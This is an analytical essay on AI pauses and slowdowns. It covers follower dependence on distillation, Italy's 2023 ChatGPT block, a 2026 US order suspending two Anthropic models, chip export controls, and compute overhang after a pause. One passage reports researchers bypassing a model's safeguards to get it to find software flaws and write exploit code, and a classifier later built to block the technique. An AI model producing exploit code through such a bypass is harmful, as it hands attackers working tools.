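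Anthropic's forecast gives a rough idea of how much China's AI progress depends on chip loopholes and distillation. The company wrote in May 2026 that if the United States closed the loopholes and disrupted distillation, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the lead was 7 months at the time and American progress continued at a constant pace, Chinese developers would have to advance at only 15 to 75 per cent of that pace for the lead to reach 12 to 24 months in the 20 months to January 2028. Chips and distillation together would then account for 25 to 85 per cent of China's present speed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen advances together could hold China's gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

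However, chips shouldn't count here, because a smuggled chip works just as well when American companies have paused. A slowdown takes away only what followers get from new American models and ideas, so the share that matters must be lower than these combined estimates. A third is easier to defend than two thirds, but nobody has measured the actual share.

### The arithmetic with dependent followers

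If followers owe a third of their progress to the leader, and that third disappears the moment the leader stops, they continue at two thirds of their old speed. A 7-month lead then lasts 10.5 months. If they owe two thirds, it lasts 21 months. The general formula, for a lead *L* and a borrowed share *d*, is

*L* / (1 − *d*)

Followers would not lose the borrowed share at once, though. A developer that is seven months behind can still distill the leader's existing models and study ideas it hasn't yet absorbed. It runs out of things to borrow only as it draws level. If the help shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, the lead lasts for

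(*L* / *d*) × ln(1 / (1 − *d*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 7-month lead then lasts 8.5 months if followers borrow a third of their progress and 11.5 months if they borrow two thirds. The next table applies both versions to pauses of different lengths.

| Share of progress that followers borrow | After 6 weeks | After 6 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 months ahead | 1 month ahead | 17 months behind |
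| A third, lost at once | 6.1 months ahead | 3 months ahead | 9 months behind |
| A third, lost gradually | 5.7 months ahead | 1.8 months ahead | 10.3 months behind |
| Two thirds, lost at once | 6.5 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| Two thirds, lost gradually | 5.7 months ahead | 2.4 months ahead | 4.2 months behind |

Followers' dependence on the leader hardly matters in a six-week pause. In a six-month pause, it can let the leader stay ahead comfortably rather than narrowly. It greatly reduces the damage from a two-year pause but never quite removes it. If American companies with a 12-month lead stopped together, they could pause for 14.6 to 18 months before losing that lead, assuming followers borrow a third of their progress from them. That is enough for the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but well short of the many years Lifland has in mind.

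Slowing down has the same limit as stopping, at least if followers lose the leaders' help as soon as it stops. If American companies worked at half speed, a 7-month lead would last 21 months, compared with 10.5 if they stopped, but either way they would delay their own progress by 10.5 months. Slowing down may still be preferable because it would give them longer to use what they learned from each new model.

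None of this helps a company much if it pauses alone. If only Anthropic pauses, Chinese developers lose little, because they can still distill OpenAI's models and read Google's papers. Anthropic's American rivals do their own frontier research, so they are unlikely to depend on Anthropic for as much as a third of their progress. Even if they did, and lost that help immediately, a two-month lead would last only three months.

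The kind of slowdown also matters. Withholding a release keeps a new model from distillers and conceals what it can do, but a thief can still take the weights. Stopping research leaves nothing new to steal, but followers can still distill the models already on sale. Companies that wanted to pause together would therefore do better to block distillation first. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation partly because it may be fixable. Blocking it at the start of a pause would bring the result closer to the "lost at once" rows. Blocking it a year earlier, while American research continued at full speed, would help more. If distillation supplies a third of Chinese progress, the American lead would grow by four months in that year, and Chinese developers, working at two thirds of their old speed, would need six months to make up those four.

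## Slowing AI by order of one government: bans, suspensions and chip controls

A government can force companies to stop, while a company that pauses can only hope that its rivals pause too. But a government's order covers only certain places, firms or goods, and people can often get what they need elsewhere. Italy blocked a single product in 2023. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered one company to deny foreigners access to two models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China, which limits an input to AI development rather than a finished service.

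### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT, and objected that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. It restored access on 28 April, after explaining more fully how it used personal data, giving Europeans a way to object, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

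The order got results as a privacy measure within a month. It had no visible effect on AI development, and the authority had not intended one. OpenAI, which had launched GPT-4 two weeks earlier, continued its research as before. Other European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT, but none copied the block.

The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) provided the first evidence on how the block affected people's work, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They followed about 8,200 programmers on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, and compared the change in Italians' output after the block with the change in output in Austria and France over the same days. Anything that affected all three countries, such as the approach of Easter, would cancel out.

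The economists mainly measured whether a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Programmers who listed an employer or other organisation normally had about a 2.4 per cent chance of publishing one on a given day. On the first two working days of the block, that chance fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, or about half. The economists found no significant difference over the next three working days. They also found none at any point in broader measures of activity, or among programmers who listed no organisation.

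*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper, and it does not support the fall of a half as a general result. It uses data on more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison group and compares four working days on either side of the block. Overall, it finds no significant change in the quantity or quality of output. The daily chance of any productive activity, normally 23 per cent, rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 2, which rules out anything close to a halving.

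The newer paper did find some differences between groups. Programmers with accounts opened in 2017 or later were about 10 per cent more likely to be active in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced programmers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other outstanding tasks). The paper suggests that ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing beginners down, or that the chatbot was distracting them. The effect on beginners shrank within days.

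The effect was small partly because people could get round the block. In the 2023 paper, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point index on the first working day and averaged 21 points above the expected level over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where a user is, rose by about 9 per cent. These figures show only that some people tried to get round the block, because searching for a VPN does not prove that someone used one to reach ChatGPT, and many employers forbid such tools.

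Others didn't need to, because the order left GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky also list Claude and Bard as alternatives, although Google had so far opened Bard only in the United States and Britain. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one chatbot for a few days, and offers little evidence about what would happen if a country lost all such tools for a year.

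### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable was the public model, and Mythos had looser safeguards for vetted users. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

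The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses how to reroute their work to other models.

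#### The legal basis and the reason

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence to export something. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries.

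Neither fitted easily. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the military-intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered foreigners from everywhere. It was also unclear whether anyone had exported anything. A customer who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or code. For years the department had treated using software remotely as a service that export controls don't cover, and Mayer Brown notes that the department's opinions saying so were still on its website. The department could have replied that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

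Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

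S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through review by other departments, and said the law did not require it.

#### Whether rival models could do the same

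Anthropic repeated the researchers' work and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If those results are right, the order denied Chinese intelligence a capability that a Chinese model already had.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company wanted its products back on sale. The tests also settle only part of the question, because a government might reasonably worry more about what a better bypass would unlock than about the flaws in the report. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. No tester had found such a general bypass, though, and Anthropic says the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

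#### How it ended

The department eased the order on 26 June. A second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of bypasses. The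 rating would depend on how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily someone could find it.

The suspension therefore produced a repair and a better procedure for future cases. The repair probably did not need 18 days offline, because Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable was running, as developers routinely do. The order did little to slow research. It briefly kept foreign employees from using the newest models, which is more than most release delays do, but they could still use slightly less capable ones.

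OpenAI gained little from its rival's absence, because within two weeks of the order the government had informally restricted OpenAI too. On the day the order eased, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reports that OpenAI called such reviews unsustainable.

### Vetting models before release

The government had already outlined a more orderly method. Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which provided for a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Officials finalised the review process in August.

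In the review described by the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies measure a model's skill at cyberattacks against a classified threshold. If the model exceeds it, a participating developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before first releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during that time the developer must also limit its employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

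| | June order against Anthropic | August vetting plan |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Length | No end date | Up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Two, from one company | Closed models above a classified threshold |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency, with several agencies in the review |
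| Public text | None, until the press obtained the letter | None as of 10 September |

Reviewing a model before release spares customers the sudden loss of a product they depend on. It also gives the government time to test its suspicions, and it apparently lacked that time in June. But the plan is still hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not yet published it. The federation objects that the same official sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

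The August plan is also less voluntary than it looks. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The June order had become the threat behind the plan. This may make the review effective, but companies don't know what would trigger another letter.

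The limit on employees' access could make the review work like a short waiting period and slow research a little, depending on how strict the limit is and when it begins. Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. By that stage, staff may have used earlier versions for weeks, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. The plan also excludes open models, which are the hardest to withdraw after release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a further voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed in late September.

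### Chip controls and their reversals

Unlike the other two cases, the chip restrictions were meant to slow a country's AI development. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines needed to make similar ones. Each time the government tightened the limits, Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with a product just inside them. From 2025 the government repeatedly changed its mind about the restrictions.

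| Date | US measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on Nvidia's A100 and H100 and on advanced chipmaking machines | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Ban on high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need | Chinese companies had already built up stocks |
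| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on chip exports to most countries | The next administration rescinded it in May, two days before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | The government relented in July, and then asked for 15 per cent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue | The department changed its rules in January 2026 to review such sales case by case |

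The H200 performs more than six times as many calculations per second as the H20, which the same administration had considered too powerful to export just eight months earlier. In September 2025 the department also extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, but in November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. As of July 2026, the bureau had added nobody to the blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. Yet it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

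The AI Diffusion Rule would have created a legal category for model weights, according to Harvard Law Review. Because the government withdrew the rule, it had to rely on a more doubtful legal theory when it wanted to restrict Anthropic's models a year later.

#### Evidence that the controls slowed China

China has not been able to replace the chips it lost. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Analysts estimate that Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024. Huawei was improving more slowly than Nvidia. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that Huawei's output would provide 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4 per cent in 2026.

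Chinese developers themselves say they are short of computing power. Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could put huge amounts of computing power into research on the next generation, while his team used most of its supply to serve customers. DeepSeek wrote in its paper on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei chips. An admission of weakness in a technical paper is more believable than an executive's statement, because executives have reasons to blame a foreign government for their difficulties.

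In May 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters and China had 15 per cent. Greenblatt's formula roughly estimates that a developer with a fifth of its rival's research compute and equal labour would advance at 48 per cent of the rival's speed. On that basis alone, the Chinese lag would grow by about six months every year, but it has stayed within a range of several months since 2023. Followers can copy leaders' work, and they have other ways to get chips.

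#### Stockpiling, smuggling and substitutes

Companies usually learned of a new restriction in time to prepare for it. In August 2023, two months before the second round of controls, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. They also bought memory ahead of restrictions in 2024, when China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory sales in the first half of the year. Chipmakers rushed to buy equipment too. China accounted for 46 per cent of machine sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, in the third quarter of 2023, shortly before Dutch limits took full effect, up from 14 per cent in 2022.

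Stockpiling chips delays the effect of a rule, but by less than the size of the stockpile suggests. If a company buys a year's supply at its current rate of use, and its needs grow by 180 per cent a year, as the AI Futures simulation assumes for computing power, the supply lasts about eight months. Two years' supply lasts about 13 months. Chips also work for years after they are installed, so a company that rushes to buy before a rule takes effect is better off than if it had bought at its normal pace with no rule coming, at least until its stock runs short.

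The sudden licensing rule for Nvidia's H20 chip shows the value of surprise. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. In April, the US government sent Nvidia a letter saying that it needed a licence to export them to China, effective immediately. Nvidia had shipped only $4.6 billion worth that quarter, and it wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

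Smuggling has filled part of the gap. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, so smuggling could be a minor or a major source of supply. Its central estimate of 140,000 is far below the number of chips China bought legally that year. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in a case involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

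The controls also strengthened the case for a Chinese chip industry. In May 2024 the Chinese government set up a fund of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to invest in chipmaking. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the H20 after sales to China were allowed again, and told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. Beijing had wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022, so some of this would have happened anyway. But the American restrictions gave Chinese developers, who had preferred Nvidia, a reason to accept worse chips made in China.

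Critics of the chip controls often cite Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that "capability migrated rather than disappeared" because the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced 7-nanometre chips for the phone within a year of the controls. The timing is right, but analysts had found a simpler 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in July 2022, before the controls began, and SMIC made the phone's chip with foreign machines. TSMC of Taiwan had been mass-producing chips of that class since 2018.

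The efficiency gains are also real. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote the software that moves data between chips to make up for the slower connections. The company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. The chip restrictions probably encouraged this work. However, DeepSeek used chips that Nvidia had designed to fit a gap in the first rule, and better methods help a developer with many chips as much as one with few. DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too.

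On balance, the evidence suggests that the chip controls have slowed Chinese AI, though by an unknown amount. They have not delayed the most advanced AI, because the companies developing it are American and can buy as many chips as they can pay for. A larger American lead would help slow AI only if those companies used it to slow down.

### Scope, notice and substitutes

Italy and the Commerce Department both acted too quickly for anyone to prepare. The lack of warning made little difference to users, because they could easily switch to other chatbots and coding tools. A Chinese company that lost its supply of H100s had no such alternative, and could prepare only by buying early or breaking the law. Whoever plans an order should therefore first check for good substitutes, because if they exist, secrecy will not make the order effective.

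Advance notice matters much more where substitutes are poor. Consulting companies first lets them point out mistakes and build ways to comply, but it also lets them stockpile. Acting without warning prevents stockpiling but makes the result cruder. With a month's notice, Anthropic might have found a way to check nationality and kept Fable available to Americans. A government can avoid some of this tradeoff by acting before a product goes on sale, when no customers would lose access and distillers can't yet collect its answers.

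The government can widen an order to cover close substitutes, as it did when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 as well. It could not hold back Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone could download. Chips are easier to control abroad because so few companies can make them. Every leading AI chip depends on printing machines that only ASML builds. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell the most advanced machines to China, and this has held back Chinese chipmakers more reliably than the changing rules on finished chips have.

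Governments can restrict AI through an input only as long as they keep enforcing the restrictions and nobody finds a replacement for the input. Selling H200 chips to China eases its chip shortage, while cutting China off encourages it to build its own supply, which no foreign government could restrict. If the United States and China wanted to slow AI together, they would probably need to count and limit each other's chips, and a separate Chinese supply would make that harder.

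## Choosing when to pause and planning the restart

A developer that freezes its training runs usually keeps buying chips and improving its methods, so it can train a much larger model when the freeze ends. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang. If the developer uses the whole overhang at once, progress stops and then jumps instead of continuing steadily. People might then get less time to prepare for the most dangerous systems than if nobody had paused. The size of the jump depends on what the developer stopped, for how long, and how it restarts.

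### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year. Chips account for a factor of 2.8, the growth rate in the AI Futures simulation, and better methods for a factor of about 3.6. The company then freezes the size of its training runs for six months but changes nothing else.

Half a year of growth at these rates multiplies its chips by 1.7 (the square root of 2.8) and the efficiency of its methods by 1.9. The first training run after the freeze can therefore use about 3.2 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Without the freeze, the company would have reached the same level on the same date, but in smaller steps. The jump shrinks if the company stops more of its work:

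| What continues during a six-month freeze on training runs | Possible jump at the end |
|---|---|
| Chip buying and research | 3.2 times |
| Research only | 1.9 times |
| Chip buying only | 1.7 times |
| Neither | None |

Few companies could reach the last row, because chips they have already ordered keep arriving and other developers keep publishing ideas. A longer freeze also allows a larger jump, from 1.3-fold after six weeks to 100-fold after two years at the same growth rate.

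These figures assume that the company can immediately use everything it has saved up. Stein-Perlman (2023), in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, contrasts two simple models. In one, a developer that restarts catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it resumes its old rate of progress, so a six-month pause leaves it permanently six months behind. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to be somewhere in between, because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one. A paused developer also loses the revenue that the new model would have earned.

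### The 2023 debate over whether pauses backfire

Overhang is central to *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023), written for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers with only weaker models to study, end in a sudden jump in capabilities, and drive research to places where it is done less carefully.

Alignment researchers make progress by watching how a model behaves, trying to correct it and checking the result. Belrose feared that a pause would confine this work to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and Belrose thinks their theoretical work from those years achieved very little. Because developers can read and adjust every number inside a neural network, Belrose expected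 them to correct most faults as long as models improved gradually, and thought that almost all the risk of a catastrophe came from sudden jumps.

A commenter replied that researchers could not yet tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in its training environment. The need for feedback is also a weaker argument against pausing now than in 2023 because, as Amodei points out, researchers can learn far more from today's models.

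Belrose based the size of the jump on hardware progress. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. Over six months it would grow by only 15 per cent, so most of the chip growth in the six-month example must come from higher spending. Gloor (2023) points out in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance* that spending can drive growth only until developers reach the most they are willing to pay. A short pause would leave little hardware overhang at a company that is already near that limit or that freezes its chip budget along with its training runs.

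A long pause would also slow chip production. *yams's shortform* calls appeals to a hardware overhang almost indefensible because AI has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing. If AI developers bought fewer chips for several years, manufacturers would have less money and less reason to build factories.

The rest of Belrose's case concerns a ban that covers some countries but not others. Belrose predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, that the researchers least concerned about safety would emigrate, and that foreign governments would hurry to overtake the countries with the ban. As foreign countries caught up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the ban all at once. Belrose conceded that some of these predictions were probably wrong. They are plausible for a ban that lasts years, but hardly anyone would emigrate because one company stopped training for six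 weeks.

*Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, sets out two objections to a simple pause: it replaces gradual progress with sudden progress, and it lets China catch up if only the United States pauses. A country could suffer some of both harms, but critics cannot count both in full, because each is smaller when the other is larger. If American developers can jump straight back to their old trend, they also recover their lead soon after the restart. If they can't, they lose some of the lead, but the jump is smaller.

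### How other technologies recovered from interruptions

A few months after the debate, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, published *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (Heninger, 2023). Heninger looked at several hundred graphs from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and the other with 21 case studies, mostly of record performances. To find overhangs, Heninger looked for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, interrupted a steady trend, and rapid growth then returned the technology to that trend because its inputs had improved in the meantime.

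Only the land speed record came close to returning to its pre-war trend. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other uses, and did not properly resume until 1963. By then engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and private buyers could get them. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also went through slow periods followed by rapid growth, but for technical reasons. The fourth generation of optical cables, for example, came late because it needed three major changes at once. Prohibition in the United States seemed a more promising example, because industry had improved a great deal by the time the ban ended in 1933. Heninger could not find usable figures for the cost of making alcohol, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which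 does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper.

A commenter on Heninger's study proposed warships as a counterexample. Treaties had limited the great powers' navies until 1936, and by the commenter's count the US carrier fleet then grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found a possible overhang in the figures for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for other great powers. The figures were unreliable, in places by a factor of ten. The war also explains the shipbuilding at least as well as the end of a treaty does.

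Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They resumed after a conference at Asilomar the next year, but under strict guidelines. A ban can also drive investors and skilled workers into other fields. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, as AI does for chips, those inputs improve more slowly during the ban.

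The study is better evidence about long government bans than about company pauses. Only graphs with an outside interruption could test the theory, and Heninger does not say how many there were. A company that stops for six weeks and names a date for resuming keeps its staff, investors and chip orders, so none of Heninger's reasons applies. It can probably make up almost all the lost progress, but little is lost in six weeks. AI may also recover faster than cars or ships because a developer can use a better method on all its existing chips without building anything. One commenter noted that deep learning researchers have often broken records soon after getting better hardware.

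### Pausing early or late

Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, defines the "critical window" as the range of capabilities just before AI becomes dangerous, when extra time is most valuable. Calero argues that a slowdown should lengthen the time AI development spends in this window, and that many pauses would not.

To see why, suppose the window runs from 10 to 100 times today's effective compute. A developer whose effective compute grows tenfold a year enters it in month 12 and leaves it in month 24. The next table compares several ways of slowing down. "Full catch-up" means the developer jumps back to its old trend as soon as the freeze ends.

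| Plan | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Freeze from month 0 to 6, then full catch-up | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Freeze from month 0 to 6, then the old growth rate | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Freeze from month 9 to 15, then full catch-up | Month 15 | Month 24 | 9 months |
| Freeze from month 18 to 24, then the old growth rate | Month 12 | Month 30 | 18 months |
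| Growth of 3.2 times a year inside the window | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |

An early freeze adds no time inside the window, whether or not the developer catches up. A freeze just before the window can shorten the time inside it, because the developer skips the first part. Slower growth throughout the window adds the most time, but the developer leaves the window with a tenfold overhang.

That overhang makes the slowdown harder to maintain. As chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and anyone who breaks the limit gains more. Thieves also have more time to steal the most capable models. Calero therefore warns that staying in the window does harm unless people use the time to prepare.

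A pause that comes too early also uses up resources that a later one would need. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, and argues that developers that paused now would use up the lead they will need later for precautions such as extra monitoring or delays when a situation looks risky. Political support can run out as well. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that a badly timed or executed slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

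Waiting to pause is also dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises plans to halt a model only when auditors find the argument for its safety unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. A developer that gets close to a dangerous model also has methods for building it that others can steal. If the halt comes as a surprise, governments may have too little time to negotiate an agreement. A company that pauses now, despite some disadvantage to itself, gives them more time and shows that it is serious.

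The disagreement depends heavily on how far away the danger is, which nobody knows. Planning on three quiet years would be risky, since one version of the AI Futures simulation has AI matching top human experts in June 2027. In the example above, the window lasts only a year without a slowdown, which is little time to negotiate a treaty and build a way to verify it. Governments should therefore start the slow preparations well before they reach the window.

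This does not mean that developers should make their longest pause immediately. Calero suggests introducing a weak limit early and tightening it as evidence of danger grows, which would use up less of the lead than a full pause. But a government with the power to slow AI might, Calero warns, use that power when other tools would work better. Calero thinks a full pause still makes sense if harm would come suddenly, if there would be no warning signs, or if the preparations would take too long at any slower pace.

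### The fear that development would not recover

Some opponents of a pause worry less about a jump afterwards than about the pause never ending. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that better chips and growing investment drive AI progress, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause could scare investors away and start an "AI winter", a long period in which money and interest dry up, leaving only the gradual improvement of chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of human extinction.

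Heninger's findings partly support this fear, because bans can last and the people and money they drive away may be slow to return. Heninger also cites a study of policies that voters decided by narrow margins in state referendums. About 40 per cent were still in force a century later, but most of the others had ended within a few decades.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time. Grace compares worrying about this to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it, and future societies can decide for themselves when to restart. Grace also thinks stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little.

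This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent stop, but investment could still take many years to recover. How bad that would be depends on the purpose of the pause. Lifland wants many years of slowdown and might welcome a slow recovery, while a company that meant to stop for six weeks could go bankrupt. But a short company pause is unlikely to make investment collapse, because the company can keep selling its existing models, as OpenAI did during both of its pauses. A collapse in investment would also shrink the overhang, since developers without money would not stockpile chips.

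In the blog post "Press Play To Continue", Anton Leicht expects AI development to resume after a pause, but under worse conditions. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a critical response, lists the advantages Leicht sees in the present situation: there is little unused computing power, power over AI is spread among several actors, and liberal democracies control the supply chain. According to the critic, Leicht treats a pause as a new draw from all the ways AI development could go, and thinks it would be unwise to draw again because the current draw is better than average.

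However, the effects of a pause on these conditions are somewhat predictable. A six-week pause would hardly change who makes the world's chips. That might change over several years, because China is building its own supply, but China is doing so whether or not American companies pause. Unused computing power would build up during a long pause, although a government could limit this by restricting chip purchases too. Leicht's argument is a serious objection to a pause of several years without an agreement with China, but a weak objection to a short pause.

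### Planning the restart

Stein-Perlman advises anyone who limits training runs to think beforehand about when the limit will end and what will replace it. After the six-month freeze in the first example, a regulator could raise the limit gradually, letting training runs grow tenfold a year from the level at which they stopped. Training runs would not jump in size, and developers would stay six months behind their old schedule. But developers would still have 3.2 times as much effective compute as the limit allowed, and would press the regulator to let them use it.

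If the regulator released that overhang evenly over two years, training runs would grow about 18-fold a year instead of the normal tenfold. Over five years, the rate would be about 13-fold. Belrose was therefore right that even a gradual restart brings faster growth than normal, but the difference is small if the restart is long enough.

According to an estimate Calero uses, final training runs take only about a tenth of the computing power a company devotes to research and development. Calero would therefore cap the total computing power for research and development, with a separate limit on single training runs as a backstop, and let the cap rise over time. Companies could earn a higher cap by producing an approved safety case. The cap could follow a schedule set in advance, or tighten automatically when progress passed a threshold. Calero acknowledges that capping each company separately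 would hold back only the leaders, so followers would catch up.

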